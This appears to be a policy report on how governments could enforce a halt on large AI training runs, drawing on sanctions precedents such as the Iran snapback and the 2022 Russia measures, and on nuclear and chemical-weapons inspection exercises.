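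UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds all UN members without ratification. It requires them to pass and enforce laws that keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons from terrorists and other non-state groups. The resolution called for first reports within six months. Nearly all states eventually filed one, but the committee responsible still found considerable gaps in national laws when it reviewed progress in 2016 and 2022.

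An AI agreement could avoid some of this delay by requiring the national law to be in force before a country joins, or before the training limit is raised. Other governments could easily check this by reading the statute, but they would learn less from it about whether officials could use the law in time.

### Rehearsing the order

A legal walk-through tests whether the necessary powers are in force. Government lawyers draft the actual order for an invented violation and take it through every approval a real one would need. The exercise costs little and requires no inspectors or police.

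In an illustrative exercise, the organisers tell the lawyers at nine in the morning that a company is running 100,000 chips in a declared data centre and has refused to explain the workload. The lawyers have a power-meter reading and a secret intelligence report. They must choose the statute, write the required finding and decide how much of the secret evidence the company may see. Their order must also tell the operator which chips to switch off and what to do with saved copies of the model. The officials who would approve a real order then review it, and the organisers record how long each takes. A second team acts for the company and asks a retired judge to suspend the order that afternoon.

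The exercise might reveal that nobody can sign the order when the minister is abroad, or that the best evidence is too secret to use in court. Participants in a walk-through of the June order would probably have raised the problem of users' nationality and asked why a rule about military intelligence applied to all foreigners. The lawyers could keep the corrected draft on file but would have to revise it when the law changed, as it did with the tariff ruling. The retired judge's decision would not bind a real court, and the company might ignore even a legally perfect order.

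### The civil-liberties objection

A government that can stop a dangerous training run overnight can use the same power to punish a company it dislikes. The June order gave critics good reason to worry about this, because Commerce acted by secret letter, without a hearing, against one company that was already fighting the Pentagon in court. Rozenshtein notes that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Diana Shutzer, a lawyer for the customer that sued, objected in the Spencer Fane statement that an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

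Commerce used the Export Control Reform Act, which exempts most decisions from the usual judicial review of government agencies, so a challenger must find other grounds, such as a constitutional violation. The order also had no end date. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* reports that it would have stayed in force until Commerce sent another letter. Emergency measures can last for decades, and presidents have renewed the national emergency over Iran every year since 1979.

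Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent statutory process based on technical facts. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also called for third-party assessments and protection against political favouritism. The Kill Switch Act adds a duty to report each order to Congress. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act has the firmest time limits. Emergency regulations lapse after 30 days, or sooner if Parliament does not approve them within seven days of receiving them. Ministers can make new regulations, but must defend them again.

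Most of these safeguards would not slow the first order, because review comes afterwards. Requiring a judge's approval beforehand would protect companies better. Approval might take only hours if a judge were on call, but a contested hearing could take longer than a short training run.

Another way to limit the power is to reserve it for extreme danger. Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave lawmakers a draft bill that would confine government action to imminent, catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Critics complained that this would let technology companies decide how many deaths were acceptable. The imminence requirement is the greater problem for a training halt, which is meant to stop a run before anyone can show what the model will do. A trigger based on a FLOP count would let officials act earlier and leave them less room for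 favouritism, as long as the company could see enough of the evidence to dispute the count.

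## Can sanctions be prepared in advance, and do they work?

A stop order binds only people whom the government can reach. If a foreign state carried out a forbidden training run, or sheltered a company that did, other governments would probably turn to economic sanctions. They would freeze the target's money, block exports to it and forbid their own companies to deal with it. Officials can prepare almost all of this before a violation, which can cut the delay from months to hours. They have much less control over whether the target gives in.

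### What a prepared list contains

A prepared sanctions list is a file of named targets, evidence and draft orders that officials complete before any violation. Each entry begins with identifiers, such as the company's name in its original script, former names, registration number, addresses and owners. Banks use software to match these details against their customer records, and without a registration number they may confuse the target with an innocent firm of the same name. Ownership matters because American rules block any company at least half owned by sanctioned parties, even if it is not listed itself.

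The evidence file records why each target is on the list. It needs a secret version for ministers and an open one for judges, since European courts have annulled sanctions when governments could not support their reasons. Before a violation, the file can show only that a company is able to run or supply a forbidden project, so officials must leave space in it for evidence of the violation.

The draft order cites a law, usually one that grants emergency economic powers, and states what the order forbids. Exemptions protect people who depend on the target, such as a hospital that stores its records in the target's cloud. An AI sanctions list would also need to exempt payments for inspections and for shutting chips down safely.

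Allied governments need matching draft orders, or the target can move its business to a country that has issued no order. This is the slowest part to prepare. The European Union, for example, can impose sanctions only if all 27 members agree.

### Which targets matter for AI training

The supply chain for AI chips depends on a few companies, most of them in countries that cooperate with the United States. Scher and colleagues note that Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and that TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the advanced processors inside them. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the lithography machines that print the most advanced circuits. Two or three companies dominate production of the specialized memory that AI chips need. China is building its own supply chain, which would weaken sanctions against it.

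A company that is essential for building a data centre may have little influence over a training run already under way. The table gives an illustrative judgement of how sanctions on each kind of target would affect a 29-day run on 100,000 chips.

| Target | What sanctions would do | Effect on a run in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chip designers and manufacturers | Stop new chips and spare parts | Small, because the operator already has its chips |
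| Cloud providers | End the rental of computing power | Could stop the run within hours, if the developer rents chips from a company that obeys |
| Data-centre operators | Cut off foreign maintenance and software | Probably small within a month |
| Power companies | Cut off electricity, or foreign fuel and equipment | Large if the host government helps, otherwise small |
| Banks and investors | Freeze accounts and block loans | Small, because the developer has already paid for most of what it needs |

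Sanctions mainly threaten the next training run, except where the developer rents its chips. They would be more useful for deterring a violation, or for gradually weakening a project that takes years, than for stopping a run that ends in four weeks. They can also provoke retaliation. China restricted exports of rare-earth metals, which many industries need, during its 2025 trade dispute with the United States.

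### Snapback: sanctions that nobody could veto

Any of the UN Security Council's five permanent members can normally veto sanctions. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, reversed the effect of the veto through its "snapback" clause. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*, explain how the clause worked.

1. A country that took part in the deal notified the council that Iran was seriously failing to keep its commitments.
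2. If no member proposed a resolution to continue the relief from sanctions within ten days, the council's president had to propose one.
3. The council had to vote within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the resolution failed, the old sanctions returned automatically after the thirtieth day.

The council was therefore voting on whether to keep the sanctions off, and a veto would bring them back. The nuclear deal's own dispute procedure could take 35 days before the notification, so the full process could last 65 days.

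It mattered which countries tried to use the clause. The United States tried in 2020, two years after leaving the deal, and nearly all the other council members replied that it no longer had the right. Britain, France and Germany were still in the deal when they notified the council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the clause expired. China, Iran and Russia rejected the notification in a letter reproduced in Iran Watch's *Iran-China-Russia Joint Letter to the United Nations Security Council* (2025).

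The 30 days also gave the two sides time to bargain. South Korea, then the council's president, introduced the required draft on 8 September but did not schedule a vote while talks continued (Security Council Report, 2025). Two days later the IAEA announced an agreement with Iran on resuming cooperation. The Europeans had offered to extend the deadline if Iran returned to talks with the United States, met its inspection obligations and dealt with its highly enriched uranium. According to the Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*, the Europeans concluded that Iran "did not engage seriously".

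The draft resolution to continue Iran's sanctions relief received four votes in favour on 19 September, with nine against and two abstentions (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*). It needed nine to pass, so it failed without a veto. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month extension failed a week later, and the sanctions returned on schedule on 27 September.

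The clause shortened the procedure but did not speed up the decision to start it. France told the council that in 2019 Iran had stopped honouring its commitments, six years before the Europeans acted. The sanctions did not restore inspections, and Iran responded by moving to suspend its new agreement with the IAEA.

Russia and China have never accepted the result. They argue that the notification was invalid and that all UN sanctions ended on 18 October 2025, when the resolution was originally due to expire. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), this dispute has hampered the committee that oversees the sanctions. Between late September 2025 and early June 2026 it held no meetings, and it approved neither an American update to the list of targets nor the eight experts proposed to monitor violations. It did consider 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze, which suggests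 that some governments were treating the freeze as binding.

The dispute also disrupted council business beyond Iran. By August 2026 the council still had not agreed who would lead its committees that year, the longest such delay in its history, according to The National's *Iran sanctions dispute paralyses UN Security Council in record eight month deadlock* (2026). In September Russia and China vetoed an extension of the expert panel's mandate. Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the panel had never had any members, because appointing them required consensus.

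The United States then began seeking a new multinational body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*, 2026). A group of countries set a precedent for this when it created its own monitoring team for North Korea after a Russian veto ended the UN panel in 2024 (Associated Press, *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring*, 2026).

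An AI agreement could copy the reversed vote. Sanctions under the MIRI draft would then take effect unless the United States and China both agreed to stop them, so neither could veto its own punishment. Sievers and Daws point out that all five permanent members had to accept the Iranian clause in advance, and Washington and Beijing would have to do the same. The waiting period would need to be much shorter, since the 30 days in the Iranian clause is one day longer than the run on 100,000 chips. The rule would also have to cover the inspectors' appointments and updates to the list, which the Iranian clause left open to obstruction.

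### The package prepared against Russia

According to *Biden's Own Aides Feared His Sanctions Wouldn't Stop Putin* (Wadhams, 2022), American officials spent hundreds of hours over five months preparing sanctions to dissuade Russia from invading Ukraine. By early February 2022 they had drafted the measures and needed only to publish them. They planned to start with severe sanctions instead of building up from minor ones.

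Most of the difficulty was getting allies to agree. Boak (2022), in *When the body bags are coming out of Ukraine*, describes meetings in Brussels, Paris, London and Berlin that often lasted six hours. European governments hesitated over some export bans, which would cost their companies several billion dollars a year. When talks stalled, American negotiators put the US Commerce Secretary on the phone. The allies agreed on the bans before the invasion.

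Preparation helped the United States and its partners act quickly. On 22 February, they announced a first set of sanctions less than a day after Russia ordered troops into eastern Ukraine. A senior official said in the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Russia Sanctions* (2022) that this was much faster than in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea. The full-scale invasion began two days later. Within days, the allies had cut off Russia's largest state-owned banks and frozen about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. Daleep Singh, who helped design the sanctions at the White House, says in *Statement by Daleep Singh* (2023) that nearly forty countries joined, representing more than half the world economy.

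Early drafting explains only part of this speed. American officials proposed the central-bank freeze to allies only after the invasion, because they feared that Russia would hear of it and move the money. Boak reports that images of the bombing persuaded the Europeans to agree almost at once. A forbidden training run would produce no such images, so governments could rely less on public outrage to win over reluctant allies.

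The threat of sanctions failed to prevent the war. Singh testified that the original aim was "to deter Russia from invading Ukraine", but many of the officials who designed the sanctions doubted from the start that they would work. London Defence Conference's *Do sanctions deter* (2024) similarly finds that Washington and London had little hope of success.

Researchers disagree about why the West did not deter Russia from invading Ukraine. SWP's *Failing to Deter Russia's War against Ukraine* (2022) blames Western misperceptions of Russia. Renz, writing in the US Army War College's quarterly, agrees that Western governments misjudged the Kremlin's motives, but argues that they never set out a clear deterrence strategy, so there was none to fail. The article *The War in Ukraine* emphasises Russia's expectations, arguing that a government planning a short offensive may go ahead even if it knows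 that a long war would be ruinous.

That last explanation is the most worrying for a halt on AI training. A government that expected superintelligence within a month, and a decisive advantage from it, might not care much about losing export markets for years. Sanctions also take time to do damage. Russia's economy shrank by 2.5% in 2022, according to its central bank, which was less than Singh had expected, and the war was still going four years later.

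### Do threats succeed more often than sanctions?

Imposed sanctions have a mediocre record. Gary Hufbauer and colleagues, who compiled the best-known collection of cases, judged sanctions at least partly successful in about 34% of 174 cases from the First World War to 2000. The political scientist Robert Pape re-examined the 40 successes reported among 115 cases in an earlier edition of the collection and accepted only five.

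A newer collection, the Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions dataset, covers 1,412 cases from 1945 to 2005. It includes disputes that ended with a threat, which older research mostly left out. Studies using it generally find that targets give in more often to threats than to sanctions already in force. The size of the gap depends on how researchers define success, particularly whether they include negotiated compromises.

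Threats can succeed more often than imposed sanctions without putting more pressure on a target. Suppose governments threaten 100 targets with the same sanctions, and 40 give in at once because the sanctions would hurt them too much. The governments impose sanctions on the other 60, and 15 of those eventually give in. Threats succeeded in 40% of cases and imposed sanctions in only 25%, because the most vulnerable targets gave in early and only the more stubborn ones were sanctioned. This is a selection problem, meaning that the two groups differ in ways that affect the result.

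Governments also choose whom to threaten. Many cases in the newer dataset are trade disputes, often between friendly countries, in which the target loses little by conceding. These cases are a poor guide to how a nuclear-armed state with a secret AI project would respond.

Successful deterrence is even harder to count, because the deterred action never happens. Obama administration officials later argued that a threat to cut Russian banks off from SWIFT, the messaging network for international payments, had kept Russia from advancing further into Ukraine in 2014. According to an essay from Tufts University, this claim is difficult to verify, and any such effect was short-lived.

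If a published threat of sanctions works during a halt, it will deter the would-be violators who fear sanctions most. Because of this selection problem, those who start a forbidden run anyway will mostly have decided to accept the sanctions, and governments will need another way to stop them.

### Automatic triggers or discretion?

An automatic trigger imposes a penalty when a specified event occurs, without a new political decision. This saves time and makes the threat more believable, because the target cannot hope that leaders will back down. If leaders have discretion, they can leave a finished package unused. In February 2026 the United States had further sanctions on Russia ready but showed no sign of imposing them, according to the Kyiv Post's *US, EU Prepare New Russia Sanctions as Kremlin Signals No Shift*.

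Leaders may have good reasons to wait, such as a promising negotiation or doubtful evidence. Sanctions triggered by power readings alone, for instance, could punish an operator whose chips were doing lawful work. The trigger could instead be conduct that both sides can observe, such as a host country keeping inspectors out after the 24-hour deadline.

For example, an arrangement could make only the mild and reversible penalties automatic. If a host country missed the deadline for admitting inspectors, its companies would lose new chip shipments and access to rented foreign computing. They would regain both as soon as inspectors entered the site. Ministers would decide separately whether to freeze bank accounts. A penalty imposed by mistake would then disrupt trade for a few days, and the host country would have an immediate reason to let inspectors in.

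The target must also believe that it can avoid the penalty by complying. In early 2022 many Republican senators wanted to sanction Russia before any invasion. Chuck Schumer, the Senate's Democratic leader, objected that this would mean "taking away the disincentive from Russia invading" (WorldECR, 2022).

Countries can still sabotage automatic rules. The World Trade Organization adopts rulings in trade disputes unless every member, including the winner, agrees to reject them, which makes them almost impossible to block. But appointing appeal judges requires consensus. The United States blocked the appointments, so the appeal body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019. As with the Iranian sanctions, a country that could not veto the decision could prevent the appointments needed to apply the rules.

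### Published lists or secret ones?

A penalty can deter a target only if the target knows about it. President Biden warned publicly of "the most severe sanctions that have ever been imposed". Singh thought this could only mean freezing the central bank's reserves, according to CNAS's *How America Wasted Its Most Powerful Economic Weapon* (2025). Yet he testified that the freeze apparently surprised Putin. Secrecy kept about $300 billion within the allies' reach but also meant that their most powerful sanction probably did little to deter the invasion.

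Publishing the list would have given Russia time to protect itself. Good Authority's *Biden hopes sanctions will deter Putin. It may not be so easy* argues that a threat is credible only if the target cannot easily counter it, for example by finding other trading partners. Similarly, Chinese technology companies reportedly stockpiled advanced memory chips for AI in 2024 because they expected new American restrictions.

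How much a government should hide depends on how easily the target can move its assets. A bank balance can leave the country in seconds, but dismantling and moving a data centre with 100,000 chips would take weeks. Governments could therefore publish the triggers, the kinds of penalty and the names of large data-centre companies, but keep account numbers and the names of front companies secret. Secrecy would not stop a target that already expected a ban on chip sales from stockpiling chips, but governments could limit stockpiling by capping sales during the halt. The MIRI draft would let the Executive Council cap annual chip production for a similar reason.

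### A dry run with banks and customs

Governments can test a sanctions list without sanctioning anyone. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises financial firms, has tried part of this. After 2022 it assessed sanctions controls at more than 90 firms and used test data to check whether their software recognised sanctioned names.

In an illustrative dry run for an AI agreement, the organisers invent a laboratory with a dozen subsidiaries to keep the real sanctions list secret. A minister signs a mock order at 9 a.m. Officials send the invented names to ten banks, three cloud companies and the customs services across several allied countries, and record when each one has loaded them.

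Each bank then receives 200 test payments through a copy of its screening system, so no real money moves. Fifty involve the laboratory under altered spellings or through its subsidiaries, and 150 involve innocent companies with similar names. A bank that stops 45 of the first group and 30 of the second catches 90% of the forbidden payments but also blocks 20% of the lawful ones. The organisers can trace each error to the list or to the bank's software. If every bank misses the same subsidiary, the list probably lacks an identifier.

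The cloud companies search test accounts for the laboratory's customers and practise suspending any they find. Customs officers receive export papers that describe a crate of dummy AI servers as "video-game equipment". The crate is addressed to a freight company in a third country, and the company's director also manages one of the laboratory's subsidiaries. The organisers note whether officers stop the crate and whether an allied customs service would have let it through.

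That afternoon the minister cancels the mock order, and the organisers measure how long normal business takes to resume. Banks can be slow to deal with a former target even when the law allows it. Many large European banks stayed away from Iran after the 2015 deal lifted sanctions, partly because they feared American penalties. A violator that expects banks to avoid it even after sanctions are lifted has less reason to switch off its chips.

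## How do nuclear and arms-control bodies test their responses?

Nuclear regulators and arms-control inspectorates have rehearsed their responses to emergencies and violations for decades, so governments preparing to enforce a training limit would have examples to copy. Most of these exercises test guards, emergency teams or inspectors, and few test whether a government would punish another state.

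### The exercise cycle

The IAEA explains how to run an exercise in *Preparation, Conduct and Evaluation of Exercises for Detection of and Response to…* (2020). This non-binding guide is for police, customs officers and others who may have to find stolen or smuggled radioactive material. The agency's *Preparation, Conduct and Evaluation of Exercises to Test Security Contingency Plans at Nuclear Facilities* (2018) covers attacks on nuclear sites. It contains its contributors' advice rather than official IAEA guidance, but it describes much the same cycle of preparation, conduct and evaluation.

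To decide what to test, organisers first divide a broad function, such as detecting radioactive material at a border, into observable tasks like checking a detector's battery or acknowledging its alarm. Each task needs a measurable standard, which the organisers take from existing plans and procedures. They then set a few objectives that the players can achieve in the time available.

They write the scenario only after this. It has to be credible, and the players must not know its details in advance. Controllers reveal it in pieces called injects, such as a report that a radioactive source has gone missing. The schedule should also be realistic. The IAEA advises against allowing five minutes in the exercise for a task that takes fifteen in real life.

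The players do their normal jobs, or describe how they would do them. Controllers supply the injects and keep the exercise to its plan, while evaluators record what the players do and compare it with the standards. Evaluators should not work for the organisations being tested. Other people may act as smugglers or witnesses, and a safety officer can stop the exercise.

Players may have more or less freedom during the exercise. In free play they respond as they think best, which gives evaluators a more accurate picture of whether the plans work. Controllers sometimes have to steer players back to the scenario, but in its 2018 text the IAEA advises them to correct mistakes only when absolutely necessary. Organisers can also skip slow periods to save time, but this is a bad idea when the delay itself matters, such as when guards must arrive before attackers break through a series of barriers.

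Each type of exercise can answer different questions. The table combines the two IAEA texts.

| Exercise | What it can test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Tabletop | Gaps in plans, and decisions by senior officials | Whether staff would arrive in time and equipment would work |
| Battleboard (two teams plan in secret, then take turns on a map, with dice or software settling each clash) | Tactics against an opponent who reacts | Real movement, communications and equipment |
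| Drill | One skill or procedure, usually within one organisation | Coordination between organisations |
| Field exercise | Speed, equipment and coordination under realistic conditions | Anything too dangerous or expensive to do for real |

The IAEA's guide does not cover scripted and rehearsed displays that nobody evaluates. These can reassure the public but cannot show that a plan works. A real exercise takes much more time than a display. A tabletop exercise may take only weeks to plan, but a complex field exercise can take a year to plan and another six months to evaluate.

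Afterwards the evaluators compare their notes, look for the causes of any failures and draft a report. The IAEA suggests a scale with three marks: "strength", "area for improvement" and "not evaluated or observed". The scale has no mark for failure, and the participating organisations approve the report. This works well when the aim is to help people improve, but a rival government would have little reason to trust a report that the tested agency had approved.

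The organisations then have to correct what went wrong. The 2018 text gives an example schedule based on how serious each weakness is. In every case, the operator takes temporary measures at once. For a critical weakness, it finds a lasting solution within a month and puts it in place within three months, or before the next full-scale exercise. It has six months to correct a major weakness and up to a year to correct a minor one.

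The text suggests a full-scale exercise every one to three years, with extra ones if the threat or the plans change, or if many key staff leave.

### Mock attacks on American nuclear plants

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has tested power-plant guards with mock attacks since 1991. In these "force-on-force" inspections, a trained team tries to reach a set of safety equipment and pretend to destroy it. The inspectors choose equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Both sides fire blanks, and lasers register the hits.

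According to a background paper by NRC staff, inspectors first spend a week at the plant, where they study its defences and run tabletop drills to find weak points. They design the mock attacks with help from US special forces. Over the next two weeks the attackers rehearse, and plant staff can object to anything they find unrealistic. The exercises take place during a second week on site, while a separate shift of guards protects the plant.

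After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC shortened the interval between inspections from eight years to three, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*. The NRC also set standards for the mock attackers' fitness, weapons skills and tactics. Before that, plants often recruited the attackers from their own guards. The nuclear industry still manages the attacking teams, but the NRC and its military advisers supervise them.

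The NRC has used four labels for the outcome:

- "effective", if the guards protect the chosen equipment;
- "marginal", if the attackers destroy some of it before the guards stop them;
- "ineffective", if the attackers destroy or disable all of it;
- "indeterminate", if something such as a controller's mistake makes the result unclear.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* lists 33 exercises held across 18 inspections in 2025. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. The NRC cancelled three others because of bad weather and a government shutdown. Between 2018 and 2025 it recorded eight ineffective exercises, with no more than two in any year.

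The NRC classified all eight failures as having "very low" security significance, the lowest of its four grades. Someone who read only the grades would not learn that mock attackers had destroyed enough to damage a reactor. If governments used similar tests for AI enforcement, they would need to publish the outcome as well as the official rating of its significance.

Results were much worse in the 1990s. *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026) reports that 27 of the 57 plants tested by 1998 failed, even though their owners had strengthened security beforehand. Lyman, a physicist at the Union of Concerned Scientists and a longstanding critic of the NRC, accepts that plants have improved greatly since then. He estimates that 5% to 10% still fail each year. That roughly fits the NRC's count for 2025, although the agency recorded no failures in 2020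 or 2024.

Most plants pass the exercises, but NRC staff write that the exercises still reveal weaknesses that inspectors could not easily find by reading a plant's security plans.

#### Does advance notice flatter the results?

US nuclear plants know in advance when mock attackers will test their guards. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, watched three of these inspections for *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) and found that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave plants 8 to 12 weeks' notice. The mock attacks GAO saw followed the same daily schedule and usually began soon after the agreed period opened, so guards could guess when to be ready. At one plant, an employee made gestures during a safety check that may have revealed the attackers' targets. A 2003 GAO report found that plants used more guards in the exercises than on a normal day.

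The NRC gives notice so that plants can arrange two sets of guards and everyone knows the attack is not real. According to CBS News, NRC officials argued that an unannounced exercise could end with someone being shot. Nobody can measure how much the notice improves the results, because the NRC does not stage surprise attacks for comparison. But a plant that fails after two months' notice would probably not do better without it.

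The NRC could reduce the problem while still giving advance notice, for example by varying the hour of the attack. It could also let the exercise continue after the guards have won. The exercises GAO saw stopped at that point, so a strong outer defence could leave the inner defences untested.

Poor organisation can spoil a test as well. At one plant, GAO saw mock attackers get inside the protected area in all three scenarios. They reached their targets in two, but it was unclear whether the guards had already hit them. Misuse of the laser equipment and poorly trained controllers, some of them volunteers with no security background, contributed to the confusion. The NRC required the plant to install more security equipment immediately, and its inspectors stayed until the plant had done so. The plant's owner told GAO that it then spent $37 million on improvements over six months. A second inspection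 found the defences adequate.

#### Who decides what the attackers may do?

The mock attackers must stay within the "design basis threat", a partly secret description of the number of attackers, weapons and tactics that a plant must be able to resist. A plant that passes has shown that it can resist this threat, but not necessarily a stronger attack.

In 2003, the NRC revised its description of the attack that plants must defend against. Its staff removed certain weapons after plant owners objected to the cost of defending against them. NRC officials said that further analysis had led to the change, but GAO thought the process created the appearance of industry influence. The commissioners then left out two more weapons that their staff considered plausible. They did not think private guards could reasonably defend against these weapons, but they had no written criteria for deciding what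 was reasonable.

An AI enforcement exercise would have the same weakness. The organisers would have to decide how many chips the imaginary violator has, how well it hides them and whether a government protects it. AI companies know the most about these matters, but those that want training to resume would benefit if the violator were easy to stop.

#### The 2026 changes

In April 2026 the NRC's commissioners decided to hand most of this work to the plants (Safford, 2026, *Staff Requirements*). After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, each plant will run its own exercise and the NRC will observe. Each inspection will include one exercise, down from two in 2025. Plants are already gaining a larger role in writing the scenarios. The NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program* estimates that its revised security inspections will need about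 half the resources they used before.

The NRC is also dropping the labels "effective" and "ineffective". In Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026), the NRC official Jeremy Groom argues that the labels made both sides focus on winning instead of learning. He adds that plant staff know their own buildings best, so involving them will make the scenarios more realistic. He says the NRC will still choose the target.

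The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) compares the new exercises to professional wrestling, because plant managers will control both the attack and the defence. It also questions whether the change is legal, since Congress passed a law in 2005 requiring the NRC to run such tests.

If governments made an enforcement exercise a condition for raising the training limit, it would have to be possible to fail. Groom may be right that people learn more when they aren't scored, so governments could hold unscored exercises for practice and have outsiders run a scored one before deciding whether to raise the limit.

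### A nuclear emergency across 75 countries

The IAEA's ConvEx-3 exercises, held every three to five years, test how countries work together after a nuclear accident. The latest began on 24 June 2025, lasted 36 hours and simulated a release of radioactive material from Romania's Cernavodă power plant. More than 75 countries and 10 international organisations took part, according to the IAEA's *Global Nuclear Emergency Exercise Concludes, Testing International Response in Simulated Reactor Accident* (2025).

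Officials had to share information, warn the public and decide how to protect people as the accident developed. Romania's neighbours Bulgaria and Moldova coordinated their protective measures. Teams from seven countries measured radiation from the air and on the ground. The organisers used a social-media simulator to test public communication and added cyberattacks and physical security threats to the scenario.

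An AI enforcement exercise would need many of the same things, including contacts in dozens of governments who can be reached at any hour and a shared account of the facts. ConvEx-3 shows that an international body can organise this on a large scale. At 36 hours, it is also about half as long as the 2.9-day training run on 10,000 chips, so its pace would suit an exercise that simulates a fast violation.

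In a nuclear accident, however, almost everyone wants the same outcome, and the country with the damaged reactor has good reason to accept help. A government hiding a training run would benefit from prolonging the confusion. An enforcement exercise would therefore need a team to play that government by disputing the evidence, delaying the inspectors and offering other countries reasons to stay out of it.

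The IAEA announced the successful conclusion of its ConvEx-3 exercise on the day it ended, before compiling the participants' feedback. The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, which also took part, said work to analyse the results and identify gaps was still under way. If a decision about resuming AI training depended on such an exercise, the organisers would have to evaluate the results before announcing success.

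### The test-ban treaty's readiness clause

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, is the closest precedent for requiring readiness in advance. Article IV requires the treaty's verification system to be "capable of meeting the verification requirements" when the treaty enters into force, so governments set up a preparatory commission to build the system beforehand.

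The clause is weaker than a precondition. Under Article XIV, the treaty takes effect 180 days after 44 named states have all ratified it, whether or not the inspectors are ready. Article IV does not define a test that the verification system must pass or name anyone to judge the result. It also covers only verification. The treaty lets its members recommend collective measures against a violator or take the case to the United Nations, but does not require them to show beforehand that they could do either effectively.

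The treaty is still not in force after thirty years, as IPPNW's *30 years later* (2026) notes, although its signatories observe the ban. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reports that several states whose ratification is required have not ratified it. They include the United States and China, the two countries the MIRI draft depends on. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

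The commission nevertheless built most of a worldwide network of more than 300 monitoring stations and laboratories, which detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests. The readiness clause gave governments a reason to pay for the network while the treaty's future was uncertain.

A similar clause in an AI agreement would create different incentives. Under the test ban, a government that wants to keep its freedom to test can decline to ratify. During an AI halt, the restriction would already apply, and a successful exercise would help to lift it. Governments that wanted to resume training would have reason to prepare quickly, but also to make the exercise easy.

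### Field exercises in Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia

The monitoring stations can detect an explosion but may not prove that it was nuclear, so the treaty lets member countries request an on-site inspection. The treaty's Executive Council must decide on a request within 96 hours. At least 30 of its 51 members must approve the inspection, and no country has a veto. Inspectors must reach the country within six days of the request. They may search an area of up to 1,000 square kilometres for up to 130 days.

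No real inspection can happen until the treaty takes effect, so the commission has used large field exercises to prepare. The first, in September 2008, took about 200 people to Semipalatinsk, a former Soviet nuclear test site in Kazakhstan. For about four weeks, inspectors used around 50 tonnes of equipment to look for signs of an imaginary test. They showed that a team could live and work at a remote site and combine several search methods. They also found problems with equipment and procedures that the commission spent several years working on. It held three smaller build-up exercises before the next large one.

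The second exercise ran for five weeks in November and December 2014 near the Dead Sea in Jordan, and used about 150 tonnes of equipment. Inspectors searched an area of nearly 1,000 square kilometres in the fictional state of Maridia, while other experts played Maridia's government and negotiated with them over access. The inspectors used 15 of the 17 techniques the treaty permits, including measurements of small aftershocks and tests for radioactive gases. They did not drill for underground samples, which can provide some of the strongest evidence of a nuclear explosion. The organisers concluded that the inspectors had made great progress since 2008, and then began another programme of improvements.

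The latest exercise took place in Namibia in November 2026. About 250 experts from more than 60 countries took part, according to Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026), an interview with the head of the test-ban organisation. If the evaluation takes the six months that the IAEA allows for complex field exercises, the findings will appear in 2027.

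These exercises are good evidence that a technical team can improve through repeated practice, but much weaker evidence of how governments would act. The Executive Council will not exist until the treaty takes effect, so the organisers had to write its approval into the scenario. Kazakhstan, Jordan and Namibia also volunteered as hosts, which a country with something to hide would not do.

Detection and quick sanctions did not stop North Korea's nuclear programme. The country has never signed the nuclear test-ban treaty, but the UN Security Council had demanded before its first test that it not carry one out. The council imposed sanctions five days after that test, in October 2006, far faster than it acted against Iran. North Korea then carried out five more tests.

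### Practice challenge inspections

The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members a stronger right to inspect. Any member can ask the OPCW, which carries out the convention's inspections, for a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the accused country cannot refuse. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's 41-member Executive Council vote within 12 hours to stop it. This rule resembles the reversed vote in the Iranian snapback clause, because a divided council cannot block the inspection.

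The deadlines are still fairly long. The accused country receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive at its border or airport. It may then take up to 108 hours to let them inside the site, though they can watch the exits much sooner. If it used all that time, inspectors would enter five days after the notice. By then, an operator with 10,000 chips would have passed 10^24 FLOP. The MIRI draft's 24-hour deadline would be much better suited to AI.

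Governments began practising inspections before the Chemical Weapons Convention was agreed. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, Britain held practice challenge inspections at its own military sites. These trials helped develop "managed access", which lets a host cover equipment, switch off computer screens or limit inspectors to randomly chosen rooms. The host must still make every reasonable effort to show that it is not breaking the rules. A similar arrangement could let inspectors count and test AI chips without seeing a company's models.

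The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has held mock challenge inspections with governments that volunteer as hosts. These exercises let inspectors practise travelling at short notice, negotiating access and protecting evidence. Host officials learn whom to call and what they are allowed to keep hidden.

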